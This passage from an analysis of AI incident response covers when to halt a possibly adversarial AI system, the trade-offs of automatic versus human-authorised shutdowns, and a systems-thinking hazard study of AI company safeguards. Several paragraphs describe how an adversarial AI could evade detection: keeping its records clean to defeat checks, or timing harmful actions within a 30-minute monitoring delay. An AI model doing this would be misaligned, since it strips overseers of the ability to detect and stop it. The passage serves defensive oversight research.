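$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 0.012,$$

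or about 1.2 percent. Under the simple 2 percent rule, the operators could restart. But an adversary that knows about the check might leave its records alone. If falsified records then turn up in only 10 percent of the adversarial cases too, clean records prove nothing. The chance remains 5 percent, and the operators should keep the system off.

Some first steps make sense whether the system is failing at random or acting as an intelligent adversary. Responders can stop launching new copies, cut outside connections, cancel the system's credentials and save its records where it cannot change them. At a single company, these steps cause little disruption and preserve evidence investigators will need. Responders can wait until the restart to determine what happened, when they have more evidence and time.

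This approach is harder to use when stopping the AI system is dangerous. If the system is balancing a power grid, disconnecting it might cause a blackout. The operators would need a simpler control system or trained staff ready to take over. Without such a backup, they would have to guess under pressure whether they faced a random failure or an intelligent adversary, and either mistake could do great damage.

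### Orders given in advance

An AI system can act much faster than a committee can meet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that, by the time a situation is critical, too little time may remain between detection and intervention. Authorities outside the company can start judging the situation even later, because they have to find out about it first. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government within 24 hours, after which the government could coordinate an emergency containment. California already requires notice within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which is about as long as the break-in at Hugging Face lasted.

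Authorising a response in advance avoids this delay, but it also lets anyone who can produce the right signal trigger the response, as the false stops on Polish railways showed. How much this matters depends on how much damage the response does. Suppose that halting one data centre does 1 unit of damage, and that in a real emergency an automatic halt prevents 200 units more damage than a slower human decision. The automatic halt is worthwhile unless there are more than 200 false halts for each real emergency. If a national power shutdown does 10,000 units of damage and acting faster prevents 20,000, an automatic shutdown stops being worthwhile at more than 2 false shutdowns for each real emergency, a number that an opponent who can cause false alarms may easily exceed.

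It therefore makes sense to automate small, easily reversed halts and to require a person's decision for large ones. Gruetzemacher mostly agrees. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except when loss of control has made it impossible for people to respond effectively. He also suggests that operators may need instructions to shut down critical infrastructure if they cannot reach the people in charge and have received no other orders. Such a rule would stop an adversary from protecting itself by cutting the telephone lines. But it would also give anyone who wanted a blackout a reason to cut them, and a severe solar storm might disable them by chance. Operators should at least need independent evidence of an attack, besides the loss of contact, before they shut anything down.

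His principle that a breaker should disconnect the system if someone tampers with the breaker has a similar problem. This is right for a laboratory test, where a needless stop wastes some time, but in a hospital network it lets an attacker cause an outage just by breaking the safety device.

An adversary can also exploit a plan that waits for human judgment, by burying the real alarm among hundreds of false ones or producing a plausible innocent explanation. People who have to authorise a shutdown may hesitate because they will be blamed if it turns out to be unnecessary, or nobody may decide at all, as happened at FAA headquarters on 11 September 2001.

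An emergency plan can combine an automatic halt with a later human decision, but it must specify what happens if nobody decides in time. If the halt ends by itself, an adversary only has to wait. If it continues, one false alarm can keep a system down until the person responsible is available. A halted test of a new model should stay off until someone decides, but essential services need somebody on duty at all hours who can restart them.

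A company that authorises a response in advance can also cancel it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026 because of what Zhang and colleagues describe as collective action problems. A company that pauses alone may only fall behind its competitors. Zhang and colleagues therefore want such commitments written into law, which would make them harder to abandon under pressure but also slower to correct when a threshold is set wrongly.

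### A stop command that comes too late

A prepared order is useful only if somebody can give it in time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for obstacles to this using three hazard-analysis methods from older industries. They studied a hypothetical AI company whose agents write its software, and based its safeguards mainly on what real developers have published. They did not estimate probabilities, because there is no record of past loss-of-control catastrophes from which to calculate them.

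The first method treats a company's published safety policies as the plan of a control system and checks whether there is somebody to give each command. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The policies named somebody who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could reduce it or who had the authority to pause or restrict the agents. Real companies may have such people without saying so publicly.

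The second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from Leveson's work on accidents. The analyst draws a diagram of the people and machines that give commands, the processes they control and the information that comes back. For each command, the analyst then asks how giving it, omitting it or giving it at the wrong time could cause harm. In one scenario, the safety team orders an AI system to stop only after it has produced something dangerous. This could happen even if every part worked as designed, because the alert waited in a queue or the approval procedure took too long.

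Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe reviewing their agents' sessions after the sessions end, so a warning may come after the company has started using the new code. They also question a 30-minute monitoring delay in the published material. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time.

The third method examines how ordinary variations add up. The same policy-makers set the coding standards, limits on agents, review rules and alert thresholds. If pressure to work faster leads them to relax each of these slightly, all the safeguards weaken together. This is a common-cause failure in which no part has broken. A new model can also replace the old one overnight while the monitors are still tuned to its predecessor. Reviewers who read an agent's explanation together with its code may check whether the code fits the explanation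 and miss what is wrong with both.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that this third method assumes people and systems are doing their best, not deliberately working against the controls. They present the results as candidates for a company to check against its own records. They used language models to suggest some of these candidates, which is a reasonable way to start a list, but a model may overlook the same dangers as the people who wrote its training data.

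Most of these weaknesses would be worse with an adversary. The 30-minute monitoring delay is a nuisance if mistakes happen at random, but an agent that knows about the delay can time its most harmful action to finish before anyone sees it. Faster monitoring would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. For irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the company needs to check before the agent acts, even though this makes the agent slower and less useful.
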